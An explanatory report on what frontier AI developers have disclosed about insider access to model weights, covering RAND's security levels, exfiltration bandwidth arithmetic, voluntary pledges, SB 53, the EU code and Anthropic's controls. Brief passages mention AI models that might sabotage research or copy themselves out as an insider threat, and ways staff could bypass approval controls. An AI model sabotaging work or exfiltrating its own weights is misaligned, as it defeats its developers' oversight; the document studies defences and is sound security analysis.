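# What frontier AI developers have disclosed about insider access to models and weights, 2023 to 2026

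## What does it mean to limit an insider's access to a frontier model?

Insider access controls are the rules and technical limits that determine which of a company's own people can reach a sensitive system and what they can do there. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. These companies' most sensitive systems include those that hold the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

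An insider is anyone with authorised access to the developer's systems, such as an employee, contractor or executive. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that much of the danger comes from insiders who make mistakes without meaning harm. Limiting insiders' access also limits what an outsider can do with a stolen password.

### Four things an insider might reach

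The weights are the best-known target because stealing a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model. Defenders have one advantage because a thief has to move all the data, and frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024.

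An insider can also misuse a powerful model without copying its weights. Developers' staff use internal models that the public does not have, or has only in another form, and these may have weaker refusals or less monitoring than the public versions. Anyone who can query an internal model can use its capabilities for as long as they have access, even if the weights are perfectly secured. RAND recommended that, for sufficiently capable models, developers not run any separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring.

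Training code and research secrets are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the weights report, notes that this knowledge is in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. More people also need it for their daily work.

Another target is the settings of the live product, which include the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before each user's message), the filters, and the choice of which model version answers. An insider who changes these settings alters what every customer receives without stealing anything. Security engineers treat this as a problem of integrity, separate from the confidentiality of the weights. RAND's 2024 report covers only the confidentiality of weights, not integrity, source code, architecture or training data. An announcement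 of tight limits on access to weights therefore applies to only one of the four targets.

### From a request to a log entry

At a company with loose controls, a researcher who wants to run an experiment on the weights of an unreleased model already has an account that can read the files. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) outlined an alternative in which nobody has persistent access to production-critical environments, and anyone who needs access asks a co-worker for a time-limited grant and gives a business reason. With RAND's recommendations added, the procedure is roughly as follows.

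1. The researcher starts with no access and files a request that names the model, the task and the time needed. The stated reason matters later, because a reviewer can compare it with what the researcher did.
2. A second person reads the request and approves or refuses it. This is multi-party authorisation, which companies also call "two-party" or "multi-party approval". Software has to enforce it, so that no permission exists until the approval does.
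3. The access system opens a narrow permission, for one model through one interface, and closes it again when the time runs out. Nobody has to remember to remove it.
4. Each action leaves an entry in a log that accepts additions but no edits. RAND asks for this from its second security level up, and at the fourth asks for hardware that makes the logs impossible to alter.
5. Egress control, a limit on what data can leave the network, to which destinations or how fast, applies even to a researcher who has passed every earlier step.

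Egress control can make it take decades to copy a model's weights off a server. In RAND's example, a server that holds the weights releases no more than 400 kilobytes of output an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to extract. RAND advised planners to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, because a compressed copy of a model works nearly as well and a portion of the weights may be enough to be dangerous. At one-tenth the size, extraction would still take more than 28 years.

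RAND's more flexible variant gives each of up to 50 approved researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month, and it looks weaker on the same arithmetic. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte, but 50 acting together would need 20 months, or two months under the cautious assumption about size.

People can also get around each step. RAND called it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, whether through a "force submit" button or by opening files directly instead of through the standard tool. A forgotten extra copy of the weights would defeat all of these controls. An administrator who can change the access system without anyone else's approval could also defeat them, so RAND counts changes to security code and configuration as sensitive actions themselves.

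From its third level up, RAND goes further and denies even authorised users direct read access, requiring them to work through software that makes copying difficult. It concedes that many existing workflows don't meet this requirement, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings. Much of the resistance to strict access limits arises because the researchers who most need to look inside a model use tools that give them access to all of it.

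### Least privilege, standing access and the insider-risk programme

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that the task needs. Standing access is access that a person holds all the time, rather than access that is granted on request and expires. A company can limit how much a person can access without limiting for how long, or the reverse. A contractor with a one-hour grant to every system has no standing access but far too much privilege. An engineer whose only access is a permanent permission to one small file store has standing access, but it is narrow.

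"Least privilege" can describe strict or loose limits on access. At RAND's lowest security level, it means a handful of predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. A developer could meet that definition and still let every engineer read the weights.

Technical limits cannot stop people from abusing the access their jobs give them. For this, companies run insider-risk programmes, which use vetting, training, monitoring and reporting to prevent, detect and respond to harm by their own people. RAND's version starts with background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff learn to recognise and report approaches from spies or criminals. They also know that the company monitors their use of the weights, which RAND values as a deterrent. RAND cited a US Department of Defense report that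 found people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces guidance on insider threat programmes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The guidance calls for a responsible senior official and a team that combines computer records with non-technical information such as personnel files, because a pattern of disgruntlement or conflict at work often comes before an insider crime. NIST adds that using personnel files could raise significant privacy concerns. An employee with a legitimate complaint can show the same signs, so it matters a good deal who runs the programme and to whom they answer.

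### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, labelled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, should withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND adds that bears on insiders |
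|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Access by role; a log of which account opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees (OC3) | No persistent access; a second approver for sensitive code; caps on headcount; an insider-threat programme |
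| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a waiting period, such as 24 hours, before changes to the weight interface take effect; stricter reliability checks on people with direct access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Nobody works with the system alone; weights on an isolated network or inside specialised tamper-proof hardware |

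The important boundary for insiders is between RAND's SL2 and SL3. SL2 leaves them out of its threat model, and RAND says they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Each authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer.

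An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has that service's resources, so RAND addresses this threat at SL4 and SL5 rather than SL3. The report also lists access that executives knowingly give to an attacker among the ways to steal weights. At SL4, it recommends that staff know how to report suspected illegitimate access to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about the two measures most important to limiting insider access, reducing the number of people with access to weights and limiting outputs. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered output limits an inexpensive and powerful safeguard, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. RAND wrote that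 it looked for reasonable compromises where experts conflicted, and the caps of 100, 50 and 20 are best read as compromises.

The measures are estimates of the minimum needed to reach each level, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that implemented every SL3 measure but still lost its weights to a disgruntled employee would not have been at SL3.

### Why the number of people matters: a worked example

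Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Among *n* people who can each take the weights alone, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 4.9% for 50.

Now add a rule that every access needs a second person's approval, and suppose that honest colleagues always refuse an improper request. Theft then takes two malicious people. The chance of finding at least two among the 50 is

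1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12%,

about forty times lower than without the rule. The second approver does much less in a large group: among 1,000 people the chance of at least two malicious ones is still about 26%. A developer that discloses its two-person rule but not how many people the rule covers has left out half of the calculation.

The 0.12% assumes that approvers are independent in both their intentions and their judgement. Real approvers are often friends, or teammates with the same deadline, and a subordinate who receives a request from the chief executive is hardly independent. Carelessness can also add more risk than conspiracy: if a colleague approves one improper request in ten, the risk that a single malicious person among the 50 succeeds in one attempt is about 0.5%, four times the figure for two conspirators. The starting 0.1% may be too low as well, because intelligence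 services train people and place them as job candidates at companies worth stealing from. On the other hand, two malicious people in the same company would have to find each other first, which lowers the risk.

To counter collusion, NIST suggests rotating approval duties. Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one of the two people in any operation on the weights should come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

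### What has changed since the 2024 report

Later work has extended RAND's scale. RAND's follow-up on research secrets identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. RAND describes the framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive, because it sets out what level of protection an insight would need but leaves others to decide which insights deserve it.

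Thinking about SL5 has changed the most since 2024, when RAND judged it not yet attainable and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, later proposed a national effort to reach it. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers and wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers more than RAND's report, adding research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models, and it considers their integrity and availability as well as their secrecy.

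It also puts more emphasis on personnel security, giving every position one of five sensitivity levels. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where they also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this will be enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether a company can reach SL5 without government involvement in checking its staff. They also class AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, though this first version has no measures specific to them.

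Hardware could reduce the need to trust staff. In 2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, but RAND found the technology not yet ready for production. Two years later Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so the chips may not protect weights from an insider who can enter the data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models that, according to the report, developers could build today from proven technology. Because the design requires fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access, the report recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

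### Pledge, plan, practice and outside finding

All of this concerns what a developer should do. Developers publish four kinds of information about their own controls, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

A pledge is a promise about future conduct. It is often conditional, for example that the company will have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. A pledge doesn't establish whether those safeguards exist today. A plan, such as a roadmap entry with a target quarter, is an intention that the company can drop without breaking its word. A description of current practice is a claim about what the company does now, for example that no employee can read production weights without a colleague's approval. It is the most informative statement a company can make on its own authority, but it can be incomplete or go out of date when the company reorganises.

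An outside finding comes from someone independent of the company who has examined the control itself, for example by trying to reach the weights with an ordinary employee's account. Its value depends on what the examiner saw. A rater who scores a company's published documents has assessed only those documents. A theft or leak can also be an outside finding, since it may show that a control failed or never existed, but the absence of known thefts proves little.

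Companies often mix recommendations, plans and descriptions of current practice. Anthropic's 2023 post recommends two-party control for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and states that major technology companies already use it widely. For its own systems, the post says "Anthropic is implementing two-party controls", which is somewhere between a plan and a description of practice. It gives no date and doesn't indicate how far the work had gone, so it doesn't establish whether one engineer acting alone could still open the weights in July 2023.

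## What have developers pledged, and what does the law make them publish?

Seven American developers made their first joint promise about insiders in July 2023, the same month Anthropic published its post. The Biden administration announced the promise on 21 July, and *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined later. xAI is on neither list. Some later pledges repeated the promise and others left insiders out. In 2025 lawmakers began to require companies to publish some information about insiders.

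### The White House commitments of July 2023

The companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), this includes limiting access to weights "to those whose job function requires it" and setting up a strong programme to detect insider threats. The companies also undertook to keep the weights, and do any work on them, in systems with suitable protection.

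The commitment is a mild form of least privilege. It doesn't require a second approver, an expiry date on access or a cap on how many people have it, and at a company where hundreds of people study models for a living, many jobs could require the weights. The detection programme only has to be consistent with the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those carelessly could keep this promise without changing anything.

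The commitment also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which the White House named. It therefore did not cover GPT-4's own weights. "Unreleased" describes the weights rather than the product, so a chatbot with millions of users can count as unreleased if its weights have never left the company.

The companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations and effects on society. The reports do not have to cover who can access the weights, so the public might not learn whether a company kept its promise about insiders. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not specify who would decide when that had happened.

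### From Bletchley to Seoul

The UK government invited leading AI developers to publish their policies in nine areas before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. One area was security controls, including the security of model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published answers that autumn. Each company wrote its own, so there is no common wording on insiders to hold them to, and the answers range from pledges to descriptions of current practice.

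The next joint text came from the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The companies affirmed a commitment to current best practices, including investment in "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The phrase comes almost word for word from the White House text of ten months earlier, but the Seoul pledge is vaguer on insiders because it omits the explanation about job functions and detection programmes.

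The Seoul pledge reached more companies, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Meta, xAI and Inflection also signed. The list on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page had grown by February 2025.

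Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories also pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. This mattered more for disclosure than the phrase about insiders, because outsiders can read a framework and compare it with later versions. The companies could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained what they had changed and why.

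### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

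The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that the companies accepted. Each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
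- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of the board to oversee these teams and receive their reports.

None of the four layers in the 2026 accord mentions model weights, insider threats or staff access, so the accord promises less on insiders than the 2023 commitments did. Its controls concern what the models do. They might catch an employee who tampered with a model in training, if the tampering changed the model's behaviour, but they would not stop one who copied its weights. The accord is the only one of the joint pledges to include an outside auditor, but that auditor could examine every control without asking how many people can access the weights. The accord also leaves open whether any control applies to the executives who signed it.

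Reports under the accord go to the board committee, and the quoted text contains no promise to publish them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House later said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. These are plans, and the meeting is not evidence that any company had carried them out.

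The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually cover staff access. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns.

In June 2026 Trump also ordered a voluntary process through which the federal government could examine frontier models before release. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that officials had discussed the rules with leading developers but were not publishing them, and that smaller developers objected. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking the president to release the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether companies have promised the government anything about insiders in that process.

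### What California's SB 53 makes companies publish

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main publication duty applies to "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

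These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", in the wording of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. This clause covers insiders, and it also covers the integrity of the weights, which RAND's 2024 report left out. It does not cover transfers that the company has properly authorised.

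The law requires the company to describe "how" it approaches this subject, but sets no minimum level of detail. A company can satisfy the clause on weights without stating how many people have access, whether a second person must approve that access or when it expires. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have made companies describe subjects including their testing procedures "in specific detail" and would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted version has neither requirement.

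The duty to comply with the framework may discourage detail. A company that publishes a precise rule, such as two approvals for every copy of the weights, breaks the law if it ignores that rule, while one that writes only that it limits access appropriately runs a much smaller risk. But SB 53 gives published statements a legal weight that the voluntary commitments lacked. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations.

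Companies may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Insider controls easily fall under cybersecurity, and there is a real case for secrecy, since naming exactly who approves access would help a spy choose whom to approach. Disclosing how many people are authorised, or that nobody can act alone, would help a spy much less. A company that redacts must describe what kind of information it left out and why, as far as the same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

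Several other documents go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries and individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. An annual public report on incidents is due from 2027, with the details anonymised and combined.

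SB 53's reporting rules leave a large gap for insider theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an employee copied a frontier model's weights and sold them to a competitor, the developer would not have to report the theft as such an incident unless someone was hurt or another part of the definition applied.

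According to CalMatters' digest, SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who report a violation of the act to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who knows that the company ignores its published access rules therefore has a way to report it. Those reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

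### What changed when companies complied

In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. For a company with an existing framework, the law changed the legal status of its statements and required the framework to cover the security of weights. It also made it harder to revise a framework silently, because a developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

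Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers the company's risk thresholds, protection of weights and response to incidents. Readers can compare it with Anthropic's earlier statements, and it has legal consequences. But it doesn't necessarily disclose anything new about insider access, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to state who has access, who approves it or how they check it.

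### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law covers many of the same topics. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not require any company to publish anything from 2023 to 2026.

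Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a duty to publish a framework that covers protection of unreleased weights and a review of safeguards before a company uses a model extensively internally. Davis Polk, another law firm, likewise lists security against "unauthorized modification or transfer" of the weights. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the amendments adopted a $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies will publish their frameworks, with redactions allowed, and send incident reports to the state. The similarity to California's law makes compliance simpler, but it also makes companies unlikely to disclose much about insiders under New York's law that they did not disclose under California's.

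### The EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about people. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Under the safety and security chapter, a company must set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. The measures include training staff to recognise and report insider threats. They also include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, the ability to read or change unreleased weights, and on those who can reach the systems that manage access, including administrators who could otherwise grant themselves permission.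 Companies should authorise only the people and software that need the weights, and audit that access at least every six months. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, so signing doesn't prove that a company uses any particular control.

Despite the code's stricter wording, companies need only give the full framework to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code treats theft of weights more seriously than California does. It asks companies to send the AI Office an initial report of any serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, within five days, whether or not the breach injures anyone.

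### Staff use of internal models

The pledges and laws differ in whether they address people, weights or the use of models inside the company.

| Text | People | Weights | Use of internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Access by job function; detection programme | Secure environment | No specific promise |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Insider threat safeguards, undefined | Covered by the same safeguards | No specific promise about staff access |
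| White House accord, 2026 | No insider measure | No measure | Monitoring of model behaviour in training and deployment |
| SB 53 | Protection against "internal parties"; reporting channels for staff | Published account of protections | Published approach to catastrophic risk; confidential summaries |
| RAISE Act | No public staffing figures required | Published account of protections | Review before extensive internal use |
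| EU code | Background checks; training; access audits | Detailed security measures | Protection against models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage |

SB 53 comes closest to covering internal use, but it treats that use as a source of catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. One kind is help with a biological weapon, so a framework should address the danger that an employee uses an internal model for that purpose. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an engineer who personally directed an unreleased model to break into a rival's network could fall outside that part of the definition, even though the damage might be the same.

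SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer "deploys" it, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for use or certain other purposes. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model while only its staff use it. The company's confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services may cover the model's risks, but the act doesn't require the company to disclose even there which employees can use the model or whether anyone reviews what they ask it to do.

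## What has Anthropic said about who can reach its model weights?

Anthropic has published more about access to its weights than SB 53 requires. In May 2025 it published the procedure employees must follow to get access, in which a second person approves each request and the permission expires automatically. But neither that description nor the plans Anthropic published before and after it include the number of people who can request access.

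### Recommendations in 2023 and plans in 2024

Most of the July 2023 post is advice to other companies and to governments. Anthropic compared two-party control to vaults that need two people with two keys to open, and to the review rules that manufacturers, food producers and financial firms already follow. It claimed that even AI startups with small budgets could adopt the practice, which would make it hard for any developer, including Anthropic, to cite cost as a reason not to. It also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, so that people could trace a deployed model back to the company that made it, and suggested that the US government require these practices in its contracts with AI and cloud companies.

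Anthropic wrote of its own systems only that the work was under way. Its answer to the UK government on the same subject, *Security controls including securing model weights*, added nothing. It repeated the July post's opening argument and referred readers to a blog post for the company's practices.

The next disclosure came on 15 October 2024, with a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The policy reserves stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for models with certain dangerous capabilities, such as significant help with making biological weapons. The controls that Anthropic planned for that level are on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to the policy. Several of them concern insiders:

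- An employee who needs the weights gets temporary access with the smallest possible set of permissions, after a prompt from a hardware security device, a written reason and a colleague's approval.
- Researchers use tools that give them no direct access to the weights.
- Staff hold different clearance levels, which also govern who can see training techniques and settings.
- Security staff plant bait, including fake model weights, and watch for anyone who touches it.
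- An insider threat programme encourages employees to report risks.
- An Executive Risk Council, which the company's leaders sponsor, oversees the security programmes.
- Outside testers simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders.

Anthropic called this plan non-binding. It said many of the measures were already in place but didn't say which ones, so the list doesn't show when any particular control took effect. A reader in October 2024 couldn't tell, for example, whether Anthropic already required a second approver for access to the weights or was still proposing it.

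### What Anthropic described as practice in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. The company hadn't determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the security controls as measures Anthropic had already taken, which makes it a better source on access than anything the company had published before.

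The central passage describes two-party control. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The procedure is nearly the same as in the 2024 list, but is now described in the present tense.

The report refers to more than 100 new controls, while Anthropic's accompanying announcement calls them "different" controls, which could include older ones. Neither text lists them all. The report explains four in some detail and summarises others in general terms, partly because security professionals already know them. It also says that 5.2% of employees work in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the standard's expected range of 5–10%.

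The report's account of Anthropic's own security doesn't mention several items from the 2024 list, including tools that keep researchers away from raw weights, an insider threat programme and the Executive Risk Council. It mentions bait, but not fake weights specifically. Anthropic noted that its summary omitted some controls, so these gaps don't show that the company had dropped the plans.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, lists security research projects the company was considering in February 2026. One was a pilot in which all interaction with models, including internal research and training, would go through a software interface instead of raw weights. Another was a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. Anthropic probably wouldn't have considered these pilots if it already had both practices across the company, so some researchers likely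 still worked with raw weights in early 2026. In April, it chose other projects. It may have pursued these two elsewhere, and it may well run ordinary background checks, but the archive doesn't confirm either.

### How the controls work together

If a criminal sends an infected file to an Anthropic engineer who sometimes works with the weights, the criminal still has to get past several controls in turn to reach them.

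1. Software allowlisting means that a work computer runs only programs the company has approved. The malicious program is not on the list, so the laptop refuses to start it. Anthropic claims only that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated" malware, and an attacker who finds a flaw in an approved program could still get in.
2. If the criminal does take over the engineer's account, the account alone doesn't open the weights. The criminal has to use the engineer's physical key, invent a reason and persuade a second person to approve the request.
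3. A successful request opens access for a limited time. Short grants also help the security team, because fewer people hold access at any moment and there is less activity to watch.
4. The criminal still has to move the weights out of Anthropic's network. Bandwidth limits slow the transfer, which gives the security team time to notice it and block it.

A malicious engineer already has a laptop and key, and can easily give a plausible work reason for access. Software allowlisting does almost nothing to stop this. The second approver and the bandwidth limit provide most of the protection, but the approver is a colleague who may have approved the same person many times before.

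The size of the weights helps the defender at the last step. Suppose that a leak can continue for a time *D* before anyone notices it and that data can leave at a rate *r*. A thief then gets *r* × *D* before the alarm. The full weights, of size *S*, stay inside as long as

*r* < *S* / *D*.

If a leak goes unnoticed for a day, the limit on outgoing traffic has to be below about 11.6 megabytes a second to keep a full copy of a one-terabyte model from getting out. If the security team needs 30 days to notice, the limit has to be below about 0.39 megabytes a second. The limit can be ten times higher for a model ten times larger, but it has to be ten times lower if the weights can be compressed to a tenth of their size. These numbers are illustrative because the report gives neither Anthropic's limit nor its detection time.

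Bandwidth limits do little to protect Anthropic's other secrets. At 11.6 megabytes a second, ten megabytes of source code would take less than a second to copy out. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of a data centre.

To set a bandwidth limit, engineers have to find out what data normally leaves and why, and Anthropic reported that this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Bandwidth limits are one of the two controls that matter most against a malicious engineer, but Anthropic called its own "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough in May 2025.

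An insider could also attack the access system. Anthropic has extra safeguards for the code behind its weight storage and security infrastructure. It requires extra review of some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and named teams responsible for the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

### Exceptions and standing access

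The report's list of further work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". This is unusually frank, though any large company would have such exceptions. It also means that the rule requiring any employee to get a second approval may not apply in every case. Anthropic didn't disclose how many exceptions existed or whether any applied to the two-party rule.

It's also unclear whether persistent access had ended. The 2024 list included removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, and the 2025 procedure fits that aim. But the policy in force in May 2025 had a category for insiders who had "persistent access" to systems that process weights or could request temporary access, and it excluded them from the company's protection claim. Anthropic might not have needed to mention persistent access if it had ended such access. The phrase may have been included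 only for completeness, though, and some systems that process weights may not let anyone copy them.

Other companies' systems also host Anthropic's models, so the question of who can reach the weights extends to people at those companies. According to the report, these partners must apply equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protections against their own insiders. The report does not disclose how many people at the partners have access.

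### The 2026 policy and roadmap

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest. The policy now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendation that controls should apply even to a chief executive is one of those for the industry.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. This is firmer than its position in May 2025, when it reserved the right to remove the protections if a model turned out not to need them. Because the policy still protects only the overall strength of the controls, Anthropic could replace the second approver with a measure it considered as good and remain within the policy.

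Another promise would make such a change easier to spot. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. It promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in these reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes notable controls in an appendix on model weight security, so if the company abandoned one of them, it should disclose that in a later report.

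Anthropic sets out new security work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments", although Anthropic will publicly grade its progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the whole policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He is right about the roadmap, but the policy requires the company to publish changes, and readers can check them against the archive of past goals.

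By 19 October 2026 the goals closest to insider access stood as follows.

| Goal | First target | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; two projects started |
| Study how work would function under extreme security, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Late; moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype a check on which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
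| Check training data and model behaviour against Claude's constitution, the public statement of its intended values | 1 October 2026 | Retired; parts continue |
| Move toward "eyes on everything": central records searched by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open, date unchanged |
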